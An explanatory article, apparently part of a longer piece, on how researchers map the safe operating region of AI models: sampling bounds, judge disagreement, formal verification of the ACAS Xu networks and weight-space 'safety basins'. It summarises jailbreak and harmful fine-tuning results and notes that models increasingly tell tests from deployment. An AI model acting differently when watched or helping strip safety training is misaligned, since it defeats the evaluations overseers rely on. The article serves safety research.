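# Finding where safe AI behaviour ends when a model's internals are not understood

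## What a safe operating region is and why it is hard to find

Large AI models behave acceptably under most conditions and badly under some. A condition can be the wording of a request, the length of the conversation before it, a document the model has just fetched from the web, or an alteration to the model itself. A model's safe operating region is the set of conditions under which its behaviour meets a stated safety criterion. The boundary of that region is where a small change in conditions makes acceptable behaviour unacceptable.

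Other machines have documented safe operating regions. An aircraft's flight envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes and loads within which it flies safely, is listed in its manual. Nobody can specify such a region for a large language model, mainly because of how these models are made.

A language model is a neural network, a program that passes numbers through successive layers of simple units called neurons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment with more than 100 expert contributors, describes training as a repeated process in which an algorithm responds to the network's mistakes by adjusting its weights, the strengths of the connections between neurons. Our World in Data's *Parameters in notable artificial intelligence systems* (2025) defines a model's parameters as its weights and other learnable values, and the largest models have billions or even trillions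 of them. After the first and longest stage of training, developers fine-tune the model, changing its weights again by training it on chosen examples or by rewarding the answers that people prefer and penalising the others.

The weights stay fixed while people use the model, but for each input the network computes new values, called activations, layer by layer.

With these pieces the definition can be exact. Let *x* be a condition, *M(x)* the model's output under it, and *J* the judge, meaning the rule, person or model that decides whether an output counts as unsafe. Write *J* = 1 when the judge accepts the output and *J* = 0 when it does not. The safe operating region is then

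*R* = { *x* : *J*(*M*(*x*)) = 1 }.

Text does not vary continuously, so for written prompts the boundary consists of pairs of neighbouring prompts, one inside *R* and the other outside, that differ in one word, for example. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* sets up the same problem by defining the unsafe inputs instead of the safe ones. It applies a "catastrophe detector" to the output and calls an input catastrophic if it leads to behaviour that must never occur.

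Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal ninety-nine times and harmful instructions the hundredth. The safe region therefore consists of prompts whose chance of producing a rejected output is at most some tolerance *τ*. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that one query produces a given behaviour the elicitation probability.

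### Inputs, activations and weights

Researchers look for the boundary in three different spaces, and *x* means something different in each.

A model's input space contains everything it could receive, including long conversations and the results of tool use. Users move through this space as they change the input, but the model's weights stay fixed.

Activation space is the space of a model's possible internal values. If a layer has 4,000 units, its state at any moment is a list of 4,000 numbers, or a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. A researcher can change those numbers in the middle of a computation and see whether the answer changes from a refusal to compliance. Every input produces a point in activation space, but a researcher can also set the activations to a combination that no input would produce. An edge of safe behaviour found there may not correspond to anything a user could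 type.

Each point in weight space, which has one dimension per parameter, is a complete model. Fine-tuning moves a model from one point to another, so this is the natural space for asking how far a customer can retrain a model before it stops refusing dangerous requests. Answering that question requires a fixed set of test prompts and a judge to score the replies. A safe region in weight space is always relative to those prompts, and even the model at its centre may fail on a prompt outside the set. Stability under random changes to the weights also guarantees little about the effect of the most damaging change.

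### Numbers that anyone can read and nobody can explain

People often say that the structure of these models is unknown, and they can mean two things by it. The first is that the weights are secret, since many companies let the public send requests to a model but do not release its weights. The second is that even the company's own staff, who can read every weight, cannot work out from them which requests will lead to a harmful answer.

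*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines a black box as a system whose model is unknown or "too complex to explicitly reason about". Access to the model solves only the first problem. Someone who downloads an open model has all of its weights but still doesn't know where it will fail.

The difficulty comes from training. A programmer writes the lines of an ordinary program for a purpose, and a colleague can trace a fault to one of them. With AI, "you're sort of growing it," the safety researcher Alex Mallen told VandeHei and Allen (2026) for their Axios column, *Behind the Curtain*. They report that every leading laboratory now has a team working to find out what its own AI is doing.

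### Why nobody can check every point

Not understanding a system's internals would matter little if testers could try every input, and for some systems they nearly can. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) studied a neural network that finds the runway in camera images from a landing aircraft. They varied two quantities in a flight simulator, the approach angle (1 to 7 degrees) and the distance to the runway (0.1 to 4 nautical miles), and counted a failure whenever the network failed to detect the runway.

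Two numbers describe each test, so the whole region can be plotted in two dimensions. The team's algorithm fitted a statistical model to the results so far and used it to choose the next tests. Some were where the model's predictions were most uncertain, some along the predicted edge of the failure regions, and some inside them. After 999 runs, 571 of them failures, the algorithm had mapped the failure regions. The team then weighted each point by how often a real approach would pass through it and estimated a failure probability of 0.0058.

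That boundary was found without any understanding of the network's internals. But Moss and colleagues warn that the probability depends heavily on the assumed pattern of approaches. They also computed it on a 500-by-500 grid and note that such grids may not scale to more dimensions. Roll angle, weather and time of day would each add a dimension.

Testing every combination of ten values in each of two dimensions takes 100 runs. Six dimensions take a million, and *d* dimensions take 10<sup>*d*</sup>. At twenty dimensions, a computer that ran a billion tests per second would need more than 3,000 years. For a model with a billion parameters, a grid over the weights would have a number of points equal to 1 followed by a billion zeros.

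The space of possible inputs is also too large to search exhaustively. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (10<sup>5</sup>), there are (10<sup>5</sup>)<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>500</sup> possible prompts of 100 tokens, compared with roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe. Excluding gibberish, which makes up nearly all of those prompts, would still leave too many to test: if only ten tokens made sense at each position, 10<sup>100</sup> prompts would remain. Tests also need to cover gibberish, because some attacks add a meaningless-looking string to a plain request. And 100 tokens is only a paragraph, far less than a long conversation with documents attached.

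One approach is to describe prompts using fewer dimensions. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) scores each prompt on two qualities: how indirectly it makes its request and how much authority the writer assumes. It plots the results on a 25-by-25 grid, where each cell shows the worst answer its search provoked there. The resulting heat maps show that models differ, but each cell covers countless unrelated prompts. A safe-looking cell therefore means only that the search found nothing bad enough among the few prompts it tried.

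How bad behaviour must be to count as unsafe is also a choice. Munshi and colleagues count a cell as unsafe when its score exceeds 0.5. Every cell in the map of OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini is safe by that standard, but the cells average 0.47 and the highest reaches 0.50. With a cutoff of 0.45, a large part of the same map would count as unsafe.

### What a clean test record proves

Since testers cannot try everything, they take a sample. If they send a model *n* queries and see no failures, how high could the true failure rate still be?

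If the model fails on a fraction *p* of queries, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual convention is to rule out any *p* that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The limit is therefore the *p* for which (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the limit is *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, give this as the Rule of Three. Medicine has long needed it. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* commends it to surgeons, who may be tempted to call a technique safe because their first few dozen patients came to no harm, and traces it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley entitled *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?*

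Applied to AI models, the rule gives these ceilings:

| Clean tests | Upper limit on failure rate (95%) | Failures still possible in a billion similar queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, not estimates. A model that passes 10,000 tests may have no failures, but the tests do not rule out that it will fail 300,000 times in a billion queries.

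According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), OpenAI had more than a billion active users by July 2026, so one message from each user is enough to reach a billion queries. Jones and colleagues observe that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. The top two rows of the table are therefore the realistic ones for most safety tests.

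Even those rows depend on two assumptions. The tests must be independent, so ten thousand rewordings of one question do not count as ten thousand tests. The tests must also resemble real use. Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. They add that a trial with real users brings the two closer but cannot account for later changes in what people ask. Some users also look for failures on purpose, and the Alignment Research Center points out that they may put more resources into the search than the developer did.

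A model that can distinguish tests from real deployment may behave differently in each. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models make this distinction more often than they did a year earlier. If a model does behave differently, a clean test record describes only its behaviour in tests.

### The judge draws part of the line

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the judge detects every failure, and real judges fall short of this. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave identical model outputs to eight commonly used automated judges. The outputs came from two of Meta's Llama models, under an attack that appends a machine-generated string to 520 harmful requests. Of Llama-3's 520 answers, one judge counted 1.9% as successful attacks, another counted 7.7%, and a human annotator counted 5.0%.

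Where the judges disagreed is more informative than how often they did. The eight judges unanimously cleared 918 of the 1,040 answers and unanimously condemned 10. They split on the remaining 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers that the human annotator had marked as harmful. So the judges agreed deep inside the safe region but disagreed near its edge, where their verdicts are needed to find the boundary.

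Some of this is error. One judge flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Another, the HarmBench classifier, missed 21 of the 48 harmful answers. If 10,000 tests turn up no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 300,000 per billion queries with a perfect judge, and about 530,000 with a judge that misses harmful answers as often as HarmBench's did. Better judges would make fewer of these errors, but the Alignment Research Center raises the possibility that a judge weaker than the model could not recognise certain dangerous actions at all.

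Other disputes would remain even with a perfect judge, because they are about what "unsafe" should mean. When asked for fake news, Llama-3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it as violent, and two others treated it as parody. Wan and colleagues trace such disagreements to two questions that people easily confuse: whether the model did what the request asked and whether the result could hurt anyone. The failure rate also depends on the cutoff for counting an answer as unsafe. When one AI judge scored answers from 1 to 5, the same model's failure rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or higher counted as failures and 1.3% if only 5s did.

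It is easier to agree on what counts as safe for violent content than for some other requests. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports that six AI models judging the same answers gave fairly similar safety verdicts on violence and crime. On a second group of questions, which included requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, marked most answers unsafe on the ground that a language model should not give such advice, while the other five did not. This disagreement is about policy, so it cannot be settled by measuring the model that gave the answers.

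Deliberate attacks make AI judges even less reliable, because they often produce garbled text unlike anything the judges learned from. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that in these cases judges perform on average only slightly better than chance and overstate the attackers' success. Overstating it makes a model look less safe than it is, so judge errors can make the measured safe region too small as well as too large.

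The boundary therefore depends on both the model and the choice of judge. A reported boundary has no definite meaning unless the report also names the judge and its cutoff.

### Where, how often, and whether at all

Even with a fixed judge, three questions about the boundary remain, and people often mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

Where the boundary lies is the hardest of these questions, because a full answer would also answer the others. Once Moss and colleagues knew the failure regions of their runway detector, they needed only a model of how aircraft approach to estimate the probability of failure.

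To know how often people use a model outside its safe operating region, we need only the share of real queries that lead to failures, not where those failures are. This share depends on how people use the model as much as on the model itself, so it changes when the users do. Even a failure rate as low as one in a million means a thousand failures in a billion queries.

A single bad output proves that a model can cross from safe to unsafe behaviour. Corso and colleagues call the search for such an output falsification. Proving that a model never crosses is much harder. Ten thousand searches that find nothing are not enough, because the failing prompt may be one of the 10<sup>500</sup> that nobody tried. The proof requires formal verification, which mathematically covers every permitted input. Researchers have produced such proofs for small neural networks by analysing their weights, but Corso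 and colleagues judged networks with millions or billions of parameters to be generally too large for this technique.

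## A collision-avoidance network whose safe region can be proved

Formal verification works on small networks, and the standard example is a family of networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The developers first stored the system's advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which raised doubts about whether certified aircraft computers had enough memory. A prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks that take up less than three megabytes in total. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove in *Reluplex* that these networks give the right advice.

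Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns five scores, one each for "clear of conflict", a weak left turn, a strong left turn, a weak right turn, and a strong right turn. The option with the lowest score becomes the advice. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks to use. Every network has 300 units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters.

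Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none of them had ended in failure, the 3/*n* rule would have given an upper bound of two failures per million similar encounters.

### A safety property written as inequalities

One of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the drone. It covers every encounter in which:

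- the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away;
- it lies within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead;
- its heading differs from the drone's by at least 3.10 radians, so it points almost exactly back at the drone;
- the drone flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

At those speeds the two would meet in less than a second. The property requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the lowest score. In the notation used earlier, the conditions *x* form a five-dimensional box, the judge *J* compares five numbers, and the claim is that the whole box lies inside *R*.

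### How a verifier checks every input at once

The box contains infinitely many points, so a verifier can't test them one by one and relies instead on how the network's units work. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the values it receives, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive or zero otherwise. This rule, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, gives every unit two states, on and off. As long as no unit changes state, the network's output is a linear function of its inputs. The network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that its units divide the input space into flat-sided pieces, each with its own linear formula.

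A network with two inputs and two units is small enough to work through by hand. Let *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> lie between 0 and 1, and let

*h*<sub>1</sub> = max(0, *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> − 1),  *h*<sub>2</sub> = max(0, *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>),  *y* = *h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub>.

The two diagonals of the square cut it into four triangles:

| *h*<sub>1</sub> | *h*<sub>2</sub> | Piece | Output *y* | Highest *y* |
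|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> ≤ 1, *x*<sub>1</sub> ≤ *x*<sub>2</sub> | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> ≥ 1, *x*<sub>1</sub> ≤ *x*<sub>2</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> − 1 | 1 |
| off | on | *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> ≤ 1, *x*<sub>1</sub> ≥ *x*<sub>2</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> | 1 |
| on | on | *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> ≥ 1, *x*<sub>1</sub> ≥ *x*<sub>2</sub> | 2*x*<sub>1</sub> − 1 | 1 |

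Suppose that any output above 1.5 is unsafe. The verifier uses a solver for linear inequalities to search each piece for a point where *y* > 1.5. No piece contains one, which proves that the whole square is safe. If one did, the solver would return that point as a counterexample, and anyone could confirm it by running the network.

Checking every piece is often unnecessary. Many verifiers first compute a range that is certain to contain the output, even if it is too wide. Here *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> each lie between 0 and 1, so *y* cannot exceed 2. That would be enough to prove a limit of 2.5, but not the limit of 1.5. The estimate is too high because it treats the two units as independent, when *h*<sub>1</sub> reaches 1 only at the corner (1, 1) and *h*<sub>2</sub> only at (1, 0). So the verifier splits the problem by whether *h*<sub>2</sub> is on or off. With *h*<sub>2</sub>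 off, *y* equals *h*<sub>1</sub> and cannot exceed 1, so one calculation covers two pieces. The verifier needs to split again only when *h*<sub>2</sub> is on.

If the limit is 0.5 instead, the table gives the exact boundary, a bent line through (0.5, 0), (0.75, 0.25), (0.75, 0.75) and (0.5, 1). The safe region to its left covers 68.75% of the square.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. An ACAS Xu network has up to 2<sup>300</sup> on/off patterns, or about 10<sup>90</sup>, so Reluplex waits as long as it can before splitting the search into a unit's on and off cases. It lets a unit's input and output temporarily break the ReLU rule, repairs them, and splits on that unit only after five repairs. Each split narrows the possible values of other units. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the units settled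 whether each of the others was on or off.

### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also proved that this kind of verification is NP-complete. It belongs to a large class of problems whose solutions are easy to check but for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. Their proof turns another NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to determine whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true.

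Write true as 1 and false as 0, so that "not C" becomes 1 − C. For a clause whose three terms have the values *q*<sub>1</sub>, *q*<sub>2</sub> and *q*<sub>3</sub>, one ReLU is enough:

clause = 1 − max(0, 1 − (*q*<sub>1</sub> + *q*<sub>2</sub> + *q*<sub>3</sub>)).

The result is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results for all *n* clauses, and the total reaches *n* only if every clause is true. Some additional units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. Some input therefore makes the network output *n* exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle. Counting the failing inputs, as an exact failure rate requires, is at least as hard, since the count shows whether there are any.

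### What verifiers found in ACAS Xu

Verifying the ACAS Xu networks turned out to be easier than the worst case that NP-completeness describes. Katz and colleagues checked 171 pairs of a property and a network. Reluplex proved the property in 130 cases, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time in five. The head-on property held on all 42 networks tested, and proving this took just under eight hours in total.

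All but one of the counterexamples violated the same property, which requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The property failed on 35 of 36 networks. The team later judged this behaviour acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice even when the intruder is far away, so the mistake was in the property. The remaining counterexample was a real fault in which a network departed from the lookup table, and the team planned to correct it by retraining.

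Verifiers are now much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest that gives all tools the same questions. Three tools answered all 186 questions in its ACAS Xu set within the limit of 116 seconds per question, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to 47. One of these questions, which Reluplex had failed to answer, was whether a particular network ever advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large.

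The proofs still depend on the computer's arithmetic and the verifier's code. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee a correct result. Ladner and colleagues warn that a point extremely close to the boundary may switch between safe and unsafe depending on numerical details of how the network runs. In their contest, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

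### Checking only the edge

A verifier can sometimes prove a whole set of inputs safe by checking only its edge. *Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis* (Liang, Ren and colleagues, 2022) does this for networks that are continuous and reversible, so that each output comes from exactly one input. Such a network can stretch and bend the input set but cannot fold it, so the edge of the input set becomes the edge of the output set. If the edge of the output set lies within a safe set that has no holes, so does everything inside it. In an example with two inputs, the method checked 400 pieces of the edge instead of 10,000 small squares covering the whole set.

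ACAS Xu does not meet the conditions. The team's test for reversibility requires a smooth function, and ACAS Xu uses ReLUs, which have a kink. Liang, Ren and colleagues (2023) use a weaker condition in *Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives*, but they apply it to networks whose layers never widen, and ACAS Xu widens from five inputs to 50 units.

The saving also shrinks as the number of inputs grows. Cutting each of *d* inputs into *k* intervals gives *k*<sup>*d*</sup> boxes, while the edge has 2*dk*<sup>*d*−1</sup> pieces, so checking only the edge reduces the work by a factor of *k*/(2*d*). For *k* = 100, the factor is 25 with two inputs, but with 50 inputs there is no saving.

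### Measuring the share of inputs that are safe

A proof about one box covers only that box. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) narrows down where the boundary runs across the input space by dividing the space into boxes, called probabilistic hulls, and sorting them into safe, unsafe and undecided. At each step, the algorithm takes the undecided box that an input is most likely to fall in and runs the network on sample points inside it. It chooses where to cut the box using the points whose outputs are closest to the safety limit, and a verifier then checks each piece.

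For example, in the two-unit network with a limit of 0.5, the strip of the square up to *x*<sub>1</sub> = 0.5 is entirely safe, and the strip beyond *x*<sub>1</sub> = 0.75 is entirely unsafe. If all inputs are equally likely, the safe share must be between 50% and 75%. Cutting the middle strip at *x*<sub>2</sub> = 0.25 and *x*<sub>2</sub> = 0.75 produces another safe box, which raises the lower bound to 62.5%. Further cuts bring the bounds closer to the true value of 68.75%, and the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs always runs through the undecided boxes.

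Li and colleagues used the method to check nine ACAS Xu networks against the requirement that they not advise "clear of conflict". For one network, the method took 47 seconds to prove that between 98.5% and 100% of inputs were safe. The widest range, 92.4% to 99.99%, took over six minutes. A rocket-landing controller with only 100 units was harder to check because it has nine inputs. Its ranges were 8 to 65 percentage points wide, though this may be partly because the cutoff for ignoring small boxes was coarser.

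These percentages are based on the assumption that the inputs follow a normal distribution, so a different pattern of encounters would change them. *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty* (Anderson and Sojoudi, 2020) also requires a known input distribution, but it uses random samples instead of dividing up the input space. Its method works on networks of any size, though its guarantee holds only with high probability.

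### How large the networks have become

The largest network in the 2026 contest is VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. It was also in the previous year's contest, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Its inclusion shows only that verifiers attempted it. Results for two image classifiers with 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters are a better guide to what verifiers can prove. On these, the winning tool proved 127 of 200 properties, found counterexamples to 33 and left 40 unresolved.

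The properties being checked become narrower as the networks grow. A property for ACAS Xu can cover every head-on encounter within a range of distances and speeds, while one for VGGNet16 covers small changes to the pixels of a single photograph.

### Three obstacles for a language model

A language model with a trillion parameters is about 7,000 times the size of VGGNet16. It is also harder to analyse because language models are transformers, which multiply activations together and so are not piecewise linear. Verifiers have to approximate these operations, and Liang and colleagues explain that the approximation errors accumulate from layer to layer. One set of vision transformers in the 2026 contest has only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters because its designers shrank the models to make verification feasible.

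The second obstacle is the input space, and faster verifiers would not remove it. Five numbers describe an encounter between two aircraft, and a few inequalities define all the head-on ones, but nobody can write inequalities that cover every request for help making a nerve agent.

In the contest, safeNLP comes closest to this problem. It includes a classifier with about 4,000 parameters that recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. Its designers reworded each sentence in many ways, used a language model to convert every version into a list of numbers, and found the smallest box that contains the results. A verifier can prove that the classifier is right everywhere in that box. But a new rewording may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers.

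Without a formula for harm, even a small model with few possible inputs would be hard to verify. ACAS Xu's judge compares five scores, but a language model's output is text, and no known formula determines whether a text is harmful. An AI judge could be used instead. Because it is a network with a numerical output, a verifier could in principle prove that its harm score stays below a cutoff, but this wouldn't rule out harmful text that the judge mistakenly scores as safe. Harm also depends on what someone does with an answer, which can't be determined from the text alone.

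### The guaranteed safe AI programme

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a three-part way around these obstacles. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. The proof can show that the probability of harm is below a limit instead of showing that harm is impossible.

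One way to deal with a large model's size is to verify something it produces instead of its weights. For example, the model could write a control program, and the verifier would check that program. An unsafe program would fail the check no matter how the model arrived at it. A specification is also easier to write for a single task, such as keeping a power grid's voltage within limits, than for harm in general.

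The main objection is that such a guarantee is only as good as its world model and its specification. Proving that a network never advises "clear of conflict" in a head-on encounter does not prove that the aircraft will miss each other, which would also require a model of how they move. Engineers can build that model from physics, but they have no comparable way to predict what people will do with a chatbot's answers.

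Even for networks with only five inputs, experts specified a property that 35 of 36 networks violated harmlessly. The counterexamples revealed the mistake. A property too weak to exclude some harm would be more dangerous, because the proof would succeed and nobody would have a reason to look again.

Proofs are becoming easier to produce because AI models can now write machine-checkable proofs about ordinary software. This used to take experts years, and verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI is also helping to build verifiers for neural networks. A team at Stony Brook University used Claude to write Vibecheck in two months, and it is one of the three tools that answered all 186 ACAS Xu questions.

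Proofs that are easier to produce help the guaranteed safe AI programme wherever an AI system's output is software with a clear specification. A proof could show, for example, that a program never crashes with a memory error, because "memory error" has an exact definition, which "help with building a weapon" lacks. Similar proofs could show that the software running a language model is free of memory errors, but the model could still write harmful instructions, because that depends on its weights, which the proofs would treat as data.

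## Pictures of a language model's safety basin

Formal verification works only on networks far smaller than a language model, but anyone with a model's weights can experiment on them. One simple experiment is to change the weights slightly, test the altered model, and repeat with larger changes until it stops refusing harmful requests. A landscape plot shows the results, with the original model in the middle and altered versions around it.

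### How to make a landscape plot

Let *θ* be the model's weights, a list of *n* numbers. A direction *d* is another list of *n* numbers, which sets how much each weight changes relative to the others. For a series of values of *α*, the researcher adds *αd* to the weights, runs the altered model on a fixed set of prompts, and records a safety score *S*:

*f*(*α*) = *S*(*θ* + *αd*).

One direction gives a curve and two give a surface, *f*(*α*, *β*) = *S*(*θ* + *αd*<sub>1</sub> + *βd*<sub>2</sub>). With 20 steps along each axis, a surface requires testing about 400 altered models on every prompt. The researcher can pick *d* at random, use the difference between two existing models, or search for the direction that does the most damage.

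*Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2017) showed for image classifiers that the scale of such plots can mislead. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output the same, but a weight change of fixed size becomes ten times smaller relative to the first layer and ten times larger relative to the second. Two networks that behave identically can therefore produce very different plots. Rescaling each part of the random direction to the size of the corresponding weights corrects this.

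### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, were the first to draw such plots for the safety of language models. They used four open models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-instruct, Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5. They rescaled their random directions layer by layer, so *α* = 0.1 changes each layer by a tenth of its own length, and they varied *α* from −0.5 to 0.5. At each step, they gave the altered model 80 harmful requests from the AdvBench test set. They then measured the attack success rate, which is the percentage of answers that contained no refusal phrase from a fixed list.

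Near the original model, attack success stayed about as low as in the original. Beyond a certain distance it rose sharply, which the team compares to a step function. They call the flat region a safety basin. The basin also appeared with a second set of prompts and with an AI judge, Llama Guard 2, in place of the list of phrases. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 had a wider basin than the 7-billion-parameter version.

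In sample answers along one random direction, Llama 2 refused to write a tutorial on creating and spreading computer viruses at *α* = 0 and *α* = 0.25. At −0.25 it started writing one in fluent English. At −0.5 and 0.5 it produced gibberish, which counts as a successful attack because it contains no refusal phrase. The outer parts of the plot therefore show a broken model, and the model is dangerous only in a band between the basin and the gibberish.

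The sharpness of the edge also depends on the scoring. Peng and colleagues contrast the sharp edge with their model's results on three multiple-choice subjects, which changed gradually as the weights moved. Chen and colleagues later found sudden drops in mathematics and coding as well. They attribute the difference to the type of test, since their scores depend on the text the model writes, while the earlier ones depend on the probabilities it assigns to given answers, which change smoothly with the weights.

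### VISAGE, a score for the basin

To compare models by a single number, Peng and colleagues defined the VISAGE score:

VISAGE = average of [100 − *S*(*α*)], over *α* between −0.5 and 0.5 where *S*(*α*) < 100.

Each score is the mean over three random directions. Llama 2 scored 85.32, so the altered models in the average had an attack success rate of about 15%. Mistral scored 82.04, and Llama 3 scored 90.40 when the team gave it Llama 2's system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before the user's message). Vicuna's score is 73.26 in one of the team's tables and 77.37 in another.

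As written, the formula leaves out points where every attack succeeds, so it measures the basin's depth but is a poor measure of its width. A model that was perfectly safe up to *α* = 0.05 and completely unsafe beyond it would score 100, and so would one whose basin was five times as wide. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and suggest measuring width separately in future work.

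The score also depends on the inputs. Removing the system prompt from an earlier Mistral model cut its VISAGE score from 74.11 to 20.78, although its weights stayed the same. The team also tested Llama 2 on six jailbreaks, prompts that attackers had built to get past its refusals. Four worked on the original model at the centre of the basin, but some slightly altered versions of the model resisted more of them.

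### How ten examples take a model out of the basin

A customer can make a model unsafe with a little retraining, even if its basin is wide. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 with five passes over ten harmful examples, and its attack success rate on 520 requests rose from 0.2% to 85.2%. Vicuna's rose from 2.5% to 89.2%. The team takes Llama 2's smaller rise as a sign that VISAGE predicts how well a model withstands fine-tuning, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence for that.

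They then fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples and plotted its weights after each of five passes. The weights moved out of the basin. When they added 100 safe examples to the harmful ones, the model stayed inside the basin and kept refusing harmful requests.

The team had to draw that path using the direction from the original model to the fine-tuned one. They explain that a random direction would be nearly perpendicular to the path and would hardly show it. If so, the plots along random directions that revealed the basin could not have shown the path out of it.

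### Random, worst and fine-tuned directions

In *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared different kinds of direction in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-8B-2410. They measured general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety.

To move a model in a random direction, the researchers added independent noise of the same typical size to every weight. All three models had basins, and different random directions gave nearly identical plots. The safety basin was as wide as the basin for general knowledge in Llama and Qwen but much narrower in Mistral. Because the researchers did not rescale the noise to each layer, differences in basin width between models may partly reflect the size of the models' weights.

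To find the worst direction, the researchers repeatedly adjusted an initial direction to make the model perform as badly as possible, resetting the direction's length after each adjustment. The resulting plot looks like a cliff. Every score reached its worst value at the smallest step shown, so the basin's edge must lie closer to the original model than that step.

Fine-tuning falls between the two, and where it falls depends on the data. The team plotted three cases for Qwen:

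- The direction towards an official fine-tuned version, Qwen2.5-7B-1M, looked much like a random one.
- One pass through Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, gave a narrower basin with steeper sides.
- Ten training steps on harmful AdvBench data gave a direction along which the model quickly lost all its abilities. It replied with phrases such as "Sure, here is" and no content.

A judge that only looks for refusals would call that last model unsafe, though an attacker would get little out of it.

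The distances are more surprising than the shapes. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen still scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for safety, on average, under noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 per weight. They use the total length of that noise as the basin's radius:

| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Distance moved in weight space |
|---|---|
| Random noise of 0.003 per weight | 251 |
| Official fine-tuned version, Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 152 |
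| Alpaca, higher learning rate | 101 |
| Alpaca, lower learning rate | 38 |
| Harmful AdvBench data | 27 |
| Return to the base model, before chat training | 26 |

Harmful fine-tuning moved the weights about a tenth as far as random noise that the model tolerated. The base model, which has not had safety training, is just as close to the safety-trained model. Both lie well inside the radius within which random changes do little harm, so staying within that radius does not keep a model safe. At least one ordinary fine-tune falls outside it, although Chen and colleagues say that they all stay inside. They list a distance of 359 between a Qwen mathematics model and the version that DeepSeek fine-tuned from it.

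### Why random directions miss the cliff

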